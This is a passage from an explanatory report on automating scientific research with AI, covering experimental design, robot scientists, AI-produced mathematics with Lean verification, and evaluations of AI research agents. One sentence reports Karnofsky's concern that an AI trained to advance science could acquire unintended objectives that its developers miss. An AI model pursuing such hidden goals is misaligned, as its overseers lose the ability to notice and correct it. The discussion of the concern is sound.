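with one factor for each stage. Suppose the team wants a molecule that binds to a faulty protein. If one candidate in 1,000 works, γ is 0.001 and the team needs about 1,000 tests. If AI suggests better candidates, so that one in 50 works, γ rises to 0.02 and the team needs about 50. In this formula ω becomes 20 times as large even though δ, the number of tests a scientist can do in a given time, hasn't changed. An AI that never touches a test tube can therefore save a great deal of laboratory work. But if any factor is zero, so is the product. An AI that never comes up with a question worth asking would achieve nothing by itself.

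They expect AI to help most with designs, under three conditions taken from Hassabis. The problem must have too many combinations to try one by one, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data for training. The last two conditions match Musslick and colleagues' factors of goals and inputs. On the first, Musslick and colleagues count a huge search space as an obstacle, while Hassabis counts it as a reason to use AI. Both are right, because nobody can search such a space exhaustively, but a model trained on enough examples can learn where to look.

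One of their examples shows how people and AI might divide the earlier stages. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. A program found that defendants' faces helped to predict the decision, but it didn't show which features mattered. So the researchers had it gradually alter photographs to look more like defendants whom judges were likely to release, and asked people what had changed. People noticed that the altered faces were better groomed and fuller. Grooming seems an obvious factor, but a researcher looking through the photographs would probably have missed the fullness of the face. AI models that describe pictures could now try to name the features too, so such a division of labour can quickly become obsolete.

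### Whether AI can learn research judgment

In their model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will stay hard for AI for about ten years. They don't try to prove this, and they don't rule out that AI will eventually match human judgment.

One reason for doubt comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who argued that people know more than they can tell. An experienced chemist may sense that a reaction will fail without being able to say why, so nobody can write her knowledge down as rules for a program. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this is a much smaller problem for a neural network, which could learn unspoken knowledge from examples. But good examples may be scarce. A scientist chooses a new line of research a limited number of times in a career, and it can take ten years to find out whether the choice was good.

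To get more feedback, Karnofsky suggests training one AI to use a paper's later citations to judge whether it was original. That AI could then train a second to judge originality from only the paper and the earlier literature. The second AI could score thousands of drafts from a third that was learning to write papers. But citations may favour short-term popularity, as Kitano notes, so an AI trained this way might learn to pick fashionable problems.

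Models seem able to learn part of the skill of choosing experiments. Musslick and colleagues cite BrainGPT, a language model further trained on neuroscience papers, which predicted the results of neuroscience experiments better than human experts did. Being able to predict results helps in choosing experiments. But people had already chosen the experiments in that test, and thinking of a study worth doing is probably harder than predicting its result.

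Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the ARC puzzles, which they call a "quintessential example" of abductive reasoning, or guessing at an explanation for what one observes. In January 2026 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was 54%, compared with 60% for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues expected a gap between AI and people to remain across the wide range of fields in which human judgment excels, and it may. But Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the gap has already largely closed for puzzles of this kind.

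Kitano wants research to rely less on scientists' judgment. Scientists usually pick problems that look significant, so they can miss a great discovery if the steps leading to it look dull. His AI Scientist would generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, regardless of how important they seemed. He compares this with Go programs. AlphaGo started from records of human games, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, later beat it.

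Kitano admits that science differs from Go. The number of possible hypotheses may be infinite, scientific knowledge is often vague or wrong, and experiments take time and money. Cost is probably the most serious problem. Testing a million hypotheses would cost $10 million at $10 a test, but $10 billion at $10,000 a test. He would therefore start with a standard kind of hypothesis, about how molecules interact, and automate the tests. His plan depends heavily on robots because exhaustive search can replace judgment where testing is cheap.

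Both sides also cite lucky accidents. Alexander Fleming noticed that mould was killing the bacteria in a contaminated dish and investigated instead of throwing the dish away, which Musslick and colleagues see as an example of human judgment. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical and produced a thin film, which eventually led to plastics that conduct electricity. Kitano sees the mistake as a random step outside the usual range of a search. A machine can easily take random steps, but it is less clear that it would notice, as Fleming and Shirakawa did, that an unplanned result was worth pursuing.

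Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, write that existing systems solve important problems within set limits but "do not decide which question matters". This may partly reflect how people design them. Yao and colleagues' own system, for example, starts from a question that a person supplies. A better test of whether AI can choose questions would be to have AI systems and experienced scientists rank the same research proposals, carry out a random selection of them, and see some years later whose ranking better matched the results.

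### Who does the laboratory work

Kitano cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers, which found that robots already on sale could carry out 86–89% of the experimental protocols. Musslick and colleagues are less optimistic, saying that complex experiments in biology and physics remain difficult for robots, and that the equipment often costs millions of dollars and is of little use in other fields. Materials scientists, for example, have been able to adapt relatively little of the equipment that drug researchers use.

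These claims are compatible, because a project usually needs several protocols. If a project needs five, and robots have an independent 87% chance of being able to do each one, they can do all five in about half of such projects. People would also have to connect the machines, and Kitano himself describes today's commercial equipment as fragments of a whole process.

Amodei's virtual biologist doesn't need robots, because it can give instructions to people. By Karnofsky's definition, a laboratory where AI makes every decision but people handle the mice is not fully automated. The disagreement about robots is therefore partly about what counts as full automation and partly about cost and speed. A human technician has to sleep and can't be copied, but may be much cheaper than a robot that does one job.

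Better AI may also improve robots, which Agrawal and colleagues note is likely if robotics depends on software at least as much as on hardware. Even then, surgery on a living brain will probably be among the last jobs that robots take over. That delay would matter most if human-level AI depends on advances in neuroscience.

### Aims and understanding

Musslick and colleagues make a separate argument, which would apply even if machines could do every task. They say that some of science's goals come from people's values, such as the wish for cheap and quick discoveries that improve health. Because these values change with circumstances, people should arguably always help to choose the questions and check that the research serves those values.

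The other goal is to understand the natural world, which involves describing, predicting, explaining and controlling it. A machine-learning model might predict which new materials will be stable better than any person could, without anyone understanding why they are stable. Musslick and colleagues think this may be acceptable in engineering and applied science, but that in basic science human understanding may matter more than better predictions.

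The argument about values is about what people ought to do, so it doesn't contradict a forecast like Karnofsky's. Karnofsky gives another reason to be careful about aims. An AI that learned by trial and error to advance science might also acquire objectives that nobody intended, and its developers might not notice. The argument conflicts more clearly with the view of Kitano, who wants AI Scientists to choose their own topics.

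The argument about understanding is harder to settle, because scientists already value some predictions that come without explanations. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence but doesn't explain how the protein folds, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists can use the predicted shapes to explain, for example, how a drug works, so an unexplained result can still contribute to understanding. Musslick and colleagues add that researchers have often needed a complex model before they could find a simple one that worked.

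Kitano accepts part of this argument. An AI Scientist would fail his second goal if it couldn't explain its discoveries to people, no matter how many it made.

Engineers who want to build human-level AI might not need to understand a scientific result to use it. Suppose an AI system analysed recordings from mouse brains and produced a learning rule that let a neural network keep its old skills for years. Engineers could use the rule even if no neuroscientist could say why it worked, just as developers already use language models that they can't explain.

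## How experiments are designed automatically

A program can choose experiments by calculation once it has a list of possible explanations and knows what each one predicts. The standard method is Bayesian experimental design, which uses Bayes' rule to find the experiment that should reduce uncertainty the most. It works as a loop:

1. List the hypotheses.
2. Give each one a probability.
3. For every available experiment, work out how likely each hypothesis makes each outcome.
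4. Calculate how much each experiment should reduce the uncertainty, averaged over its possible outcomes. This is its expected information gain.
5. Run the experiment with the largest gain.
6. Update the probabilities with the result and go back to step 3.

The formula for step 4 is

EIG(*e*) = H[P(*h*)] − Σ_y P(*y* | *e*) H[P(*h* | *y*, *e*)]

- *e* is the experiment, *h* a hypothesis and *y* a possible outcome.
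- P(*h*) is the present probability of the hypothesis.
- P(*y* | *e*) is the overall probability of the outcome, which is the sum of P(*h*) × P(*y* | *h*, *e*) over all the hypotheses.
- P(*h* | *y*, *e*) is the probability of the hypothesis after that outcome, from Bayes' rule.
- H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To get it, multiply each hypothesis's probability *p* by log₂ *p*, add up the results and change the sign. It is 0 for someone who is certain, and 1 bit for someone with two equally likely hypotheses.

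One hypothesis for the earlier question of how a mouse keeps its memory of one maze after it learns another is that sleep protects the memory. A rival hypothesis is that quiet rest is enough. The two start out equally likely, so the uncertainty about which is right is 1 bit. A positive result means the mouse still remembers the first maze.

In experiment A, the researcher keeps the mouse awake but undisturbed. The rest hypothesis predicts a positive result with probability 0.9, and the sleep hypothesis with probability 0.1. In experiment B, the researcher wakes the mouse several times during the night, and the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Either result of A leaves one hypothesis at 90% and the other at 10%, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so A's expected gain is about 0.53 bits. Either result of B leaves a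 split of 60% to 40%, which is 0.97 bits, so B's expected gain is only about 0.03 bits.

The program runs A and gets a positive result. The new probability of the rest hypothesis is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Repeating A would now gain 0.21 bits on average, less than before because less uncertainty remains. If the repeat came out negative, the probabilities would go back to 50% each. A single result can therefore increase the uncertainty, although an experiment can't increase it on average.

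The formula ignores cost. If A cost a hundred times as much as B, the researcher would learn more by running B a hundred times. The formula also counts only the gain from the next step. Calibrating a microscope provides no evidence about which hypothesis is right, so its expected gain is zero, even though it may make every later experiment more useful.

Real hypotheses are often computer models with many adjustable numbers, whose predictions can't be written as a short formula. Valentin and Kleinegesse (2024) give a step-by-step tutorial on designing experiments for such models. Their method works for any model that can produce simulated data, and they point out that it makes researchers state assumptions that would otherwise stay implicit.

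### When the truth isn't on the list

Suppose both hypotheses are wrong, and the mice are following scent trails they left in the first maze. In experiment A, say, this leads to a positive result 60% of the time.

After 20 mice, the program has 12 positive results and 8 negative ones. Each positive multiplies the odds in favour of rest by 9 and each negative divides them by 9. With four more positives than negatives, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, so the program assigns a probability of almost 1 to a false hypothesis. Yet if rest were the explanation, a score as low as 12 out of 20 would happen only about once in 2,400 tries. Bayes' rule doesn't detect the poor fit because, as in the earlier fire-making example, it only compares the hypotheses on the list.

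The program is also unlikely to try washing the maze before the test, which would expose the mistake because the mice would then get lost. Both hypotheses on the list predict that a mouse that has slept normally will remember a washed maze equally well, so the expected information gain is exactly zero. Because the program is already almost certain, it calculates that no experiment could provide more than about 0.002 bits.

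Researchers can protect themselves by checking whether the winning hypothesis predicts the data well, not just better than the other hypotheses do. They can also keep some of the mice for experiments that the formula doesn't select.

### Adam

Adam, which King's team presented in 2009, ran the whole loop with a real organism, baker's yeast. It looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed yeast had but hadn't matched to genes.

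Adam searched gene databases for genes that might produce a given enzyme, and tested each candidate. It grew a strain of yeast lacking the gene, with and without certain added chemicals, and compared its growth with that of normal yeast. If the gene produces the enzyme, chemicals connected with the enzyme's reaction should affect the two strains differently. Adam had a freezer, incubators and three robot arms, and could start more than a thousand growth experiments a day. A technician only had to refill supplies and take away waste, though the team advised keeping one nearby in case something broke.

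Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. It confirmed 12 hypotheses for which the team knew of no earlier evidence. Six others already had strong support in the literature. Adam's incomplete database lacked that evidence, so these six served as a check that its method worked. For one enzyme, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, Adam proposed three genes. The team purified the three proteins by hand, and all of them catalyzed the enzyme's reaction. This may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle. King's team called the new knowledge modest but not trivial.

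An earlier version of the robot shows more clearly how such a machine chooses experiments. In Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, it had to rediscover what eight genes do in a pathway that biologists already understood. It could test each gene with nine chemicals, used singly or in pairs, which made 45 combinations per gene and 360 experiments in all. Running every one would have taken more than 180 days, so the team limited the robot to five rounds, about ten days.

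According to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, while more than one hypothesis remains, the program works out what each one predicts for each experiment, then runs the experiment with the lowest expected cost of reaching an answer. This matters because the most expensive chemical cost 9,375 units and the cheapest cost 10. Suppose eight hypotheses are left. One test with the most expensive chemical would eliminate half of them. If a test with the cheapest chemical can confirm or eliminate one hypothesis, seven such tests are always enough to find the answer, and they cost at most 70 units in total.

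*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The strategy was also competitive with human performance. But the scientists had set a problem with a known answer and given the robot a model of the pathway from which it could derive that answer, so the robot didn't face the difficulty of the scented maze.

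Adam too relied heavily on people, who wrote its software and built its logical model of yeast, with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir worked on that model and, according to the University of Cambridge, also designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions, and later worked out why human scientists had overlooked these genes. Adam chose which gene to test and with which chemicals, but it could not have decided to study yeast at a different temperature.

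### AutoRA

AutoRA, a free software package, does something similar for experiments on human behaviour. One component, the theorist, fits a model to the data so far. A second, the experimentalist, uses the model or the earlier data to choose the next experimental conditions. A third runs the experiment through a website that recruits participants, then sends their answers to the theorist. AutoRA needs no robot because participants can do the tasks on their own computers.

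In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word GREEN in red ink and have to name the ink's colour. Most find it hard to ignore the word. AutoRA could vary how strong the colour is, how clearly the word shows and whether people name the colour or read the word. After each batch of answers, it would fit a new model and choose the next combinations to test.

Psychologists still have to choose the task, the factors that can vary and the range of each. They also choose the kind of model the theorist fits and the rule the experimentalist follows.

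### Random experiments against guided ones

Both systems rest on the idea that a well-chosen experiment is more informative than a random one. In a 2022 preprint, Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman tested this with simulated scientists. Each was a small neural network that had to summarise data in a simpler form, which served as its theory. The scientists collected data from an artificial world and shared what they found. Some chose experiments to confirm their theories, some to refute them or settle a disagreement, and others chose at random.

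*How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a blog commentary on the preprint, describes how random experimentation would work in research on charts. A researcher would ignore any hunches and pick at random which kinds of chart to compare and what to ask people about them. In the preprint's simulations, the random experimenters developed better theories. Dubova told the Santa Fe Institute that random experiments seemed to lead scientists to useful theories better than carefully motivated ones did.

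That world was very abstract, so Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, used AutoRA to repeat the comparison. They replaced the human participants with four established models of how people sort objects into categories, choose between gambles, perform the Stroop task and switch between tasks. AutoRA began with ten observations and ran 50 rounds of ten experiments each. The theorist always fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula for the probability of a response. The team ran each of five strategies 20 times on each model, for a total of 400 simulations.

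The table shows how much each strategy raised or lowered the final prediction error compared with random choice. A dash means no statistically clear difference.

| Strategy | Categories | Gambles | Stroop | Switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty: conditions least like earlier ones | – | – | – | – |
| Least confident: where the model is most unsure | – | – | +3% | – |
| Model comparison: where two models disagree most | +39% | +1% | +4% | +37% |
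| Falsification: where the model probably predicts worst | +25% | −2% | +4% | +23% |

Only one of the 16 comparisons favoured a guided strategy, by 2%. Model comparison, the strategy closest to the Bayesian method, lost every time.

Musslick and colleagues think the guided strategies did badly because they kept testing a narrow range of conditions. That is probably part of the reason, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. The least-confident strategy collected some of the least varied data and still matched random choice in three tasks out of four. They also cite a correlation of 0.51 between the final error and the variety of the data, but a positive correlation would mean that more variety goes with more error, the opposite of what they argue. The correlation may just reflect differences between the tasks, since the gambling task had both the largest errors and the most varied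 data.

Two features of the set-up also favoured random choice. The logistic regression was simpler than the models that generated the data, so the theorist could never arrive at the true model. The final test also covered every permitted condition equally, which favours strategies that spread experiments out. A psychologist who only wanted to know which of two theories was right would need a different test.

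The results therefore don't contradict those from the yeast robot, for which choosing experiments at random cost a hundred times as much. The robot had a finite list of hypotheses, a good model and expensive experiments. Guided design has also worked in psychology. Musslick and colleagues credit it with new models of how people weigh future rewards against present ones. But they also cite simulations in which evenly spread experiments worked better than adaptive ones for learning a continuous relationship. It might be sensible to start with varied experiments and use guided ones after the surviving models have passed some tests.

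### Variables that people chose

Even the random strategy in these simulations varied only three to six factors, all of which psychologists already knew to be important. Choosing at random among everything one could change in a laboratory, including the colour of the walls, would be hopeless.

All the methods described so far search a space of options that people have defined. In the maze example, no strategy can choose "wash the maze" if nobody has listed it as an option. Musslick and colleagues point out that many new lines of research begin when someone thinks of a new thing to change. They see the need for a predefined space as a limit on the scope of automated design, separate from the problem of wrong models.

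A search space defined by people can still contain designs that nobody would think of. Some of the best examples come from physics, where the task is often to design an instrument. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna published Melvin, a program that combined standard optical parts such as crystals, mirrors and beam splitters. It calculated what each combination would do to light and kept those that produced the quantum state the physicists wanted. Physicists later built one of its set-ups to entangle three photons in a way they had not managed to design themselves.

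In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari applied a similar approach to gravitational-wave detectors. These detectors split a laser beam, send the two halves along arms several kilometres long, and recombine them. A passing wave slightly changes the lengths of the arms, which changes the recombined light. The team's program, Urania, starts with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other parts arranged at random. It then adjusts properties such as distances and reflectivity to make the simulated detector more sensitive, much as training adjusts the parameters of a neural network. Parts that don't matter can then be removed.

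The team published 50 designs that, in simulation, beat the best existing plans for a next-generation detector. For some kinds of signal, the best design would let astronomers search up to 50 times as much space. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they could see up to about 3.7 times as far. The team has worked out why some of the designs are so good, but not others.

Nobody has built any of these detectors, so the gains depend on the simulator being right. It probably is right about light and mirrors, because physicists have long known the relevant laws. The goal is also a single number, the detector's sensitivity. Designing an experiment to find out how mice remember is harder in both respects, since no simulator of a mouse is remotely as good and nobody can say exactly what the experiment should reveal. Urania is also limited to the parts its designers included.

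### Language models as designers

Language models might remove the limit, because their training text covers far more variables than any one team would list. Musslick and colleagues suggest using them to find new variables to test, but note that the models may only rediscover known hypotheses and experiments. A current model asked about the mice would very likely suggest washing the maze, since experimenters have written about scent trails for decades. It is much less clear whether it would identify a problem that nobody has written about.

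Several recent systems use language models to design experiments. *auto-psych* (2026) describes one that studies why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. Most people find HTHTHTHT less random than HTTHHHTH, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either. Software agents based on language models propose theories in the form of small programs, design online experiments to test them and analyse the answers. An inner loop looks for faults in each theory and revises it before the next experiment, so the system can consider hypotheses outside its original list. When simulated participants followed a theory that the researchers had chosen in advance, the system reliably found it. The agents then ran series of experiments on people, and the paper describes the result as strong theory discovery. But humans chose the topic, and psychologists have published theories about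 it since at least the 1970s. The models' training text may have included these theories.

The system in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) ran its whole discovery process on Centaur, an AI model that imitates human behaviour in psychology experiments, instead of on human participants. In each round, a language model designs an experiment for each of two competing theories to distinguish it from its rival. The weaker theory is then rewritten, and the new version may include a completely new mechanism. The paper reports that theories found this way can also predict the behaviour of real people.

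Centaur imitates people imperfectly, but the paper argues that a simulator needs less accuracy to choose between theories than to estimate exact quantities. Suppose one theory predicts that most people will take the first of two offers, and the other predicts that most will take the second. If 75% of real people take the first and Centaur predicts 60%, its estimate is poor but it still picks the right theory. It would mislead the system only if its error were large enough to reverse the result. Such reversals are most likely in situations unlike those in Centaur's training data, which are also where a new discovery would be most valuable.

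A good designer also has to notice when an experiment has failed and change the right thing. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, a system designed to do this. When an experiment run on a computer produces a poor result, the cause could be a wrong hypothesis, an unsuitable design or a bug. Earlier systems usually acted on one diagnosis from a language model, and often kept adjusting minor settings of a design that could never work. SAGE generates three to five explanations, each with evidence from the failed run. A second agent rates them, and a fixed rule then decides whether to refine the method, redesign the experiment or drop the hypothesis. Runs that produce no measurements go to a separate repair step.

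SAGE produced measured results on 11 of 12 topics from five fields, while a version that used a single diagnosis did so on 5. In a blind evaluation, SAGE scored 52.0 out of 100, AI-Scientist-v2 (a successor to the AI Scientist) scored 48.2, and the single-diagnosis version scored 24.8. Most of SAGE's advantage came from writing and running code. Getting a measurement is a low standard for an experiment, because a badly designed one can also produce numbers. The comparison was between AI systems, so it doesn't show how SAGE's designs compare with a scientist's.

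To compare the results of AI and human research plans, someone has to carry out both. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang did this in 2025 for research on language technology. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated project proposals by a language model as more novel than proposals by researchers. In the 2025 study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned proposal, written by either a person or the model. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

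Scores for the model's proposals fell significantly more than scores for the human proposals on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model lost its earlier lead, and the human projects scored higher on many measures. The model dated from 2024, and later models may do better. But the change in scores shows that experts can easily overrate a plan they have only read, so any claim that AI designs good experiments should be treated with caution if nobody has run them.

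## What automated research systems have done so far

Automated research systems newer than the yeast robot Adam have produced finished, checked work in many more fields. Such work is better evidence of what AI can do than a plan nobody has carried out. The systems' strongest results are in mathematics, where research needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof.

### Mathematics up to the summer of 2026

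GPT-5 searched the literature well and found published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it did not prove anything itself. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced these as solutions to unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of problems, had missed the published solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

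In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set a fairer test, called First Proof, by releasing ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own current research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct. Most assessors accepted six solutions by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument.

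In August, OpenAI released an AI model's results on ten open problems. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a version of each proof that a computer could check.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something OpenAI considered worth publishing for about one in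 11 problems.

People seem to have done little of the mathematics. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Staff selected the significant results and edited at least one manuscript for readability. OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the model, so nobody outside the company can repeat the work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until outsiders can do so. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

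It is also unclear who chose the questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suggested that the model had come up with some of them itself, because they seemed too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model chose good questions, that would be some of the best evidence so far that AI can do the first research stage.

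### Which proofs a computer has checked

Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from steps already proved. The kernel doesn't use a language model, so how convincing an argument sounds doesn't affect whether it passes.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to the repository's own description, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites. For the others, someone has to read the argument. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 families with especially prominent problems and recorded 19 as having their headline result in Lean, two of them after only partial inspection. Five more had only a companion result in Lean. These are eight of the best-known claims:

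| Claim | Headline result in Lean, 11 October |
| --- | --- |
| The Unique Games Conjecture, about problems that fast algorithms can't even solve approximately | Yes |
| Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes roughly *n*^2.25 steps or fewer | Yes |
| Fractions can't approximate π unusually well (its irrationality exponent is 2) | Yes |
| Mahler's conjectures about the volumes of convex shapes | Symmetric case only |
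| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Partly inspected |
| No program can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | No |
| A Kakeya set in four dimensions, which contains a line segment in every direction, has full dimension | No |
| The Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects (CM abelian varieties) | No |

Xie recorded these labels without running the Lean code. Specialists found less verified work in their own areas. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven of interest and only one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

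Errors appeared almost at once. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only one day's corrections, not a full review. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

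OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent flags possible errors and another checks whether they are real, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Liu reports that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions still held after revision. Liu helped develop OSVerify, so an independent review would be stronger evidence. Still, the finding suggests that machine-written proofs may often need repair even when the theorem is true.

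AI reviewers miss many errors too. In one test, the developers of OSVerify, a method for checking proofs, compared it with a majority vote of 16 AI reviews. They used deliberately weak models and allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On attempts at First Proof problems, the majority vote caught 36% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify caught 58%. Stronger models can also all miss the same error. Twelve rounds of review by three leading systems found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, but OSVerify then found one.

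### When Lean proves a different theorem

Lean checks the theorem as written in code, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. For example, Lean rounds division down when both numbers are typed as whole numbers, so 1/2 becomes 0. A statement that some probability is at least 1/2 would then mean only that it is at least 0, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

Such mistakes are common even when people check the translation. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 published theorems into Lean and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 translations. In seven other cases, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. By 2 October, the best system had formally proved 40 of the 50 theorems, using the corrected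 statements, though mathematicians had already published proofs of all of them.

OpenAI's releases have the same problem. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional shape built from triangles, but its Lean version doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional, as *LeanReviewBench* (2026) notes and OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Leaving out an assumption makes a theorem stronger, but leaving out part of its conclusion makes it weaker.

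A larger dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 on formalising and verifying it. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, verifying the Lean code provides no evidence that the written proof is correct.

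### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result so far came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2.

Alpöge says he worked with Claude for about six weeks. He chose which approaches to pursue, and Claude developed much of the mathematics. By his account, Claude far outpaced him near the end. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

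The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent proof checkers written in different programming languages, so a bug in one would be unlikely to affect them all. Other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, which guards against the translation problem. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

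This certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalised version, which concerns a wider family of functions. The classical result settles one of OpenAI's October claims, since if every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, none has real part above 7/8. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's argument for that claim was correct.

According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human yet fully understands the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Researchers are trying to extract shorter explanations from the code. AI has therefore helped establish a major result, but mathematicians don't yet have the understanding that a proof normally gives them.

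In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The evidence for this claim is much weaker, because at the end of October nobody outside OpenAI and a committee of five physicists could assess the 1,147-page proof. The committee is withholding the proof until it is convinced that it is correct.

### How new the mathematics is

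A formal check can't establish who had an idea first. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results among OpenAI's ten from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Xie writes that the October manuscripts repeatedly present rediscovered results without citing the earlier work.

Xie also found arguments that appeared new, although AI did the first readings and the judgments of novelty are provisional. One is a method for proving that no program can solve a class of equations, and it doesn't require the construction that earlier researchers had looked for. But none of the 38 families introduced a new theory comparable in scope to the major frameworks of modern mathematics. Liu similarly thinks current systems mostly combine known techniques. Most human mathematics does too, so the results can still be important, but they don't show that AI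 has matched the mathematicians who create major new theories.

### Computational research

AI research also runs on computers, but researchers can't use a proof checker to tell whether an experiment answers an interesting question. The AI Scientist, a paper-writing system from 2024, was an early attempt to automate this research. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that made it, put the cost at about $15 a paper. When Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it independently, about 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors.

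Its successor, AI Scientist-v2, no longer needed human-written code templates. Three of its manuscripts entered blind review at a conference workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why such an acceptance is weak evidence. When NeurIPS, a leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the successes.

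Kirgis and colleagues designed a different test, the shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the agent's work. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about controlling a language model's personas, the characters it can adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for tables can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional money for experiments, and full use of a computer and the web. It could send its drafts to AI reviewers.

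People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the software that ran the agent, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable version because the first drafts were incomprehensible. They gave no advice on the research.

| Authors' score | Personas | Table data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
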